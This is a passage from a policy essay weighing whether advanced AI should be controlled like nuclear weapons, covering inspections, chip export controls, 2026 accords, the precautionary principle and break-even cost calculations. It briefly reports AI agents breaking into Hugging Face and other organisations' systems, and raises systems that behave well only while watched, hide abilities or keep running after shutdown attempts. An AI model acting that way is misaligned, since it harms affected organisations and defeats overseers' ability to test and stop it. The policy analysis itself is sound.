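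This protection would weaken as software improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²², and 16 chips could train it in a week. Uranium inspectors don't have an equivalent problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink by two-thirds every year. The draft restricts research mainly because software improvements would reduce the computation needed.

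Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, much as a centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access until chip makers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Even full access may not be enough, since OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

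Software is the hardest part to control. Inspectors can measure how much plutonium is missing after a theft, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Hatz reports that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware. Because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, the draft treaty is meant only to prevent large-scale further training of those models.

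### Why researchers still use the nuclear precedent

Some people dismiss the nuclear comparison because of these differences. Hatz argues that it can be useful even if the technologies have little in common, because researchers use it in three ways that don't involve copying nuclear policy.

Researchers who study competition in AI borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability from nuclear strategy. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies competing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the overall danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

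Researchers also draw warnings from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject an AI agreement that does the same. Ord cites the Soviet spies in the American bomb programme to argue that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last moment, because secrets would leak and competitors would be close behind.

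The third use is to widen the range of policies that people take seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, governments considered plans that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up national control of nuclear technology. That precedent makes a worldwide AI treaty seem less outlandish. But governments did not adopt those plans, so it is better evidence that they might discuss an AI treaty than that they would sign one.

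Hatz's review doesn't show how many experts consider the comparison sound, because she selected studies that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. This leaves out people who see no point in doing so. Her evidence is more useful for showing what the comparison can contribute than for judging whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### The controls in force in late 2026

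Export controls on chips are the closest existing measure to controlling AI like a weapon, because companies that break them can face legal penalties. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls restrict who can buy the chips, but not what American companies can build with them. They also don't create an international register of chips or let inspectors check how buyers use them. Because one country imposes them on its rival, they are open to the same objection the Soviet Union made to the Baruch Plan.

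On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It resembles the voluntary first step that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023. An auditor might find a dangerous project, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop it.

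Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems and the victim mistook this for a deliberate attack. Its closest nuclear equivalent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles. The announcement set no limits on either country's AI and gave neither side the right to inspect the other's data centres.

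## Whether unproven harm justifies such controls

When governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, they knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. No AI system has caused a comparable disaster, so treating AI like a weapon would mean restricting a useful technology to prevent something that might never happen.

### The costs of weapon-like treatment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against such controls in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative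 in this sense, because its probability depends mostly on events that have yet to happen.

They also expect dangerous systems to fail in small ways first. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

For accidents, they think AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no such race in nuclear power, because a reactor accident mainly harms the country where it happens. This comparison works for a faulty medical system in one country's hospitals, but less well for AI agents that break into other organisations' computers, as several developers' models did in 2026.

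*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same two authors, discusses the burdens of control. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a bottleneck. The essay estimates that rivals can match the best AI models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments might have to license each new model, ban the publication of weights and restrict where researchers can work. As training became cheaper, they would have to watch more people.

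These controls would also concentrate power. If only a few companies could build advanced models, much of the economy would depend on them, and a single flaw or stolen file could cause widespread damage.

The benefits lost to such controls are hard to estimate in advance. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, which barely existed when officials were weighing the restrictions.

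Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they can reasonably object too.

They recommend building resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, instead of controlling who can have powerful AI. Their proposed measures include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better security for hospitals and power grids. Most of these would be useful even if AI never became very dangerous.

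Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, also opposes shutting down AI development. He wrote in Scientific American that a shutdown "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and pay for AI safety research.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that in most of these scenarios the direct danger is a virus or a bomb rather than AI. If a virus that would kill everyone is possible, people might eventually build it without AI, so governments should prepare for it whoever makes it. This is good advice about malicious use, although delaying such a virus by even a few years would give vaccine developers more time. It offers less protection against loss of control, because a capable AI system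 could look for a method that nobody had guarded against.

### Waiting for evidence

Engineers make aircraft safer by studying crashes, but an extinction would leave nobody to recover or learn from it. A government that restricted technologies only after they had caused the harm in question could therefore never act to prevent extinction.

Waiting can still be sensible if better evidence is likely to arrive in time. Astronomers could keep watching the asteroid YR4 because observation was inexpensive and the possible impact was seven years away. AI developers may not get such a clear warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test systems before trusting them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet without anyone deciding to trust them with access. Tests would also be misleading if a system behaved well only while being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor regard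 deception as an engineering problem and point out that AI can help detect it.

Much of this dispute is about speed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and expects developments within two to ten years that would cause a profound jump in AI's abilities. If that is right, people will have little time to learn from smaller failures. Resilience becomes a much better strategy if progress is slower.

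When a harm would be irreversible, a lack of proof is a poor excuse for doing nothing. But this argument doesn't establish which controls to adopt, and it applies equally to every imaginable way the world could end, including some that hardly anyone would pay to prevent.

### The precautionary principle

In law and philosophy, the idea of "better safe than sorry" is usually called the precautionary principle, and it has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, produced a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on people who propose a risky activity. The 2025 call to prohibit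 superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe resembles the Wingspread version.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Saying that AI could do this does not mean the researchers think it likely, and the three lawyers accept that the exact content of the principle is still in dispute. Their argument therefore works better as a case for what the law should require than as a description of what courts would enforce.

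The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI might delay medicines that would save millions of people, or start a war over a secret data centre. Allowing development might lead to extinction. Nobody can prove that either course is safe, so a rule against unproven risks forbids both.

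Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They usually dislike a loss more than they regret missing an equal gain, and they may focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. These habits could make people too afraid of AI, but they don't show that any particular fear is mistaken.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version usefully makes companies responsible for researching the dangers of their products. This responsibility seems workable for a chemical because the manufacturer can run established toxicity tests. But no accepted test exists for the safety of a superintelligence, so the same burden of proof could amount to a permanent ban.

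Philosophers have tried to specify when strong precaution makes sense. One candidate rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, it would be absurdly cautious, since people would give up large, likely gains to avoid slightly worse, unlikely losses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes four conditions that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds:

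- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

AI seems to meet the first condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the probabilities have no sound basis actually supports this. Extinction clearly meets the third. Vermeer replies that AI fails the second because people care a great deal about its benefits. Whether AI meets the fourth is still disputed. The cautious option would also need an acceptable worst case, and a treaty enforced by attacks on a nuclear-armed country's data centres might not have one.

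### A break-even calculation

Another approach is to compare costs and benefits directly. Suppose that controls cost *C* and reduce the probability of extinction, *p*, by a fraction *r*. If extinction would cause a loss *L*, the controls are worth having when:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The break-even probability is therefore:

*p* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. If controls cost each American $10,000 in total, or a little over 1% of national output a year for ten years, and reduced the risk of death by a tenth, they would break even if that risk were 1% without them ($10,000 ÷ (0.1 × $10 million)).

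| Estimate of *p* | Source | Benefit per person | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | Lowest figure in Hadshar's comparison | $5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, by 2100 | $3,800 | 0.38 |
| 1% | Superforecasters in a later survey, if AGI arrives by 2070 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament, by 2100 | $30,000 | 3 |
| 10% | Ord, by about 2120 | $100,000 | 10 |
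| 33% | Astral Codex Ten's author, in an earlier estimate | $330,000 | 33 |

The same controls are well worth their cost if the AI experts' estimate is right, but a waste of money if the superforecasters' 2022 estimate is. The rows are not fully comparable, because Ord's figure includes collapses that leave survivors. The calculation also treats a death in 2090 as equal to one today, and discounting later deaths would make the controls look worse. It leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the controls look better.

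The answer also depends on *C* and *r*, which are at least as uncertain as *p*. If the controls cut the risk by 1% instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that restricting access to AI could make a catastrophe more likely, for example by leaving defenders without good tools. If it did, *r* would be negative, and a higher *p* would weaken the case for the controls.

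The benefits lost to controls can be counted in lives. About 60 million people die each year. If controls delayed by ten years medical advances that would have prevented 1% of deaths, six million more people would die. With a world population of eight billion, cutting a 0.38% extinction risk by a tenth would save about three million expected lives, so the controls would do more harm than good. Cutting a 3% risk by a tenth would save 24 million, four times the number lost to the delay.

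In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones works out a fuller version in which spending has diminishing returns. He starts with a 1% chance of extinction over about ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%.

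Spending is worthwhile in his model when:

*effectiveness of spending × years × value of the removable risk > 1*

The effectiveness is 0.5, the period is ten years, and the value of the removable risk is 0.6 of a year's output, so the left-hand side is 3. It would fall to 1, the threshold for spending, if the initial risk were about a third of 1%. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.03% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, far too low to justify any spending in this model. The AI experts gave 1.1%, or about 0.4% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, which is just enough to justify some spending.

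Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now, and that even 1% of US output would be over $310 billion a year.

These results support spending on safety more directly than they support weapon-like treatment. The model assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway, and it omits the costs of forgoing the technology or enforcing a ban. Jones compares his figures with the roughly 4% of output that the United States lost while limiting deaths from COVID-19, but he accepts that nobody knows whether that was the right amount. Deaths from COVID-19 were also observable, whereas he assumes the risk from AI in his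 model.

In some cases the choice of forecasters makes no difference. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the danger of biological catastrophes with the benefits of science. The two would be equal if such catastrophes killed an average of 0.16% of humanity a year. That is about 77 times the superforecasters' estimate and four times the experts', so the benefits outweigh the danger on either estimate. The AI example is harder because its break-even point lies between the two groups' estimates.

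### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

When a possible loss is large enough, almost any probability of it can seem to justify almost any cost to prevent it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, values each human life at $5 million and multiplies by the world's population. With today's population, the total is $40 quadrillion. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $4 billion, enough to make a very large scientific project seem unjustified.

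Including future people makes the problem worse. If a quadrillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing their existence counts as a thousand expected deaths. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion risk from one a thousand times smaller, so the result depends on numbers that are practically invented. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate a decision.

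Demanding near-perfect safety doesn't solve the problem. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a limit on collider risk far below one in a quadrillion per year, and concedes that some cost-benefit analyses would find this too strict. It also rejects the opposite attitude, in which scientists assume that every interesting experiment must go ahead, then use risk analysis to justify it.

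Fanaticism is a poor description of most arguments for controlling AI. A 3% chance of death is much higher than many risks that people already pay to reduce, and the results in the table above exclude anyone who has not been born. The charge is fairer when someone accepts a figure like 0.0005% and relies on trillions of future people to justify controls. The more serious problem with the higher estimates is that nobody knows whether they are roughly right.

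### Weapons banned in advance

Governments sometimes restrict weapons before seeing the harm they do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, although no country had put one there. In 1995 governments adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. At least one company was already trying to sell such a weapon, but no army had used them widely.

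Nuclear controls, too, are partly meant to prevent something that has never happened, a war with thousands of warheads. But extrapolating from one ruined city to hundreds took far less guesswork than extrapolating from today's AI systems to one that kills everyone.

The bans of 1967 and 1995 applied to weapons whose effects scientists understood well. Nuclear tests had shown what the bombs did, and doctors knew that lasers could damage eyes. Governments also gave up little. They could still hit any target with missiles launched from land or sea, and the laser protocol does not ban surgical lasers or military rangefinders. It also allows blinding as an accidental effect of the legitimate military use of other lasers.

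Neither ban has strong enforcement. The Soviet Union tested a missile system that would have sent a warhead only partway around the Earth, so the wording on orbit did not cover it. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

An older ban failed much more badly. In 1899 several powers agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and both sides then used gas on a large scale. A ban adopted in advance is unlikely to last if countries at war think the weapon could win the war, and many governments expect advanced AI to be decisive.

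These precedents support bans on specific uses of AI, such as giving a system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Governments could agree to such bans without giving up AI in medicine or industry. The precedents provide much weaker support for a ban on building capable general-purpose systems, whose benefits and dangers may come from the same abilities.

### Controls that wait for a trigger

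A compromise is to agree on strict controls now but apply them only if AI systems reach a measured level of danger. Makrehchi would leave most uses of AI to ordinary standards, audits and liability law. For extreme uses, he proposes capability thresholds, independent audits, gradual release and ways to shut systems down.

A trigger changes the break-even calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will reach the dangerous level, and that all the extinction risk comes from systems at that level. A 0.38% overall risk becomes 1.9% once the trigger is reached, which is above the 1% break-even point in the earlier example. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate could therefore oppose the controls today but support them after the trigger. A sceptic who expects AI never to reach the threshold would expect the policy to impose very little burden.

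This works only if the trigger comes early enough, the tests are accurate, and someone other than the developer judges the results. A system might also hide its abilities. After the break-ins of 2026, a sensible trigger would cover behaviour, such as continuing to run after an attempted shutdown, as well as ability.

Regulators can check the size of a training run more easily than the capabilities of the resulting model, but a size limit may catch a large, harmless model and miss a smaller, dangerous one. In 2024 California's legislature passed, and the governor vetoed, a bill that would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Druzin and colleagues quote the bill's aim of preventing catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

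Governments would also have to agree on the response in advance. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity ratings came seven months apart, which is less time than most treaty negotiations take. Makrehchi thinks traditional treaties may be too slow for AI and that regulators need to work at "software speed".

The hardest choice for supporters of resilience is whether to allow open release of the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour open models because they spread power and let more researchers look for faults, though they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government cannot undo a release. It can delay one and change its mind later, though this would mean losing some research and competition.
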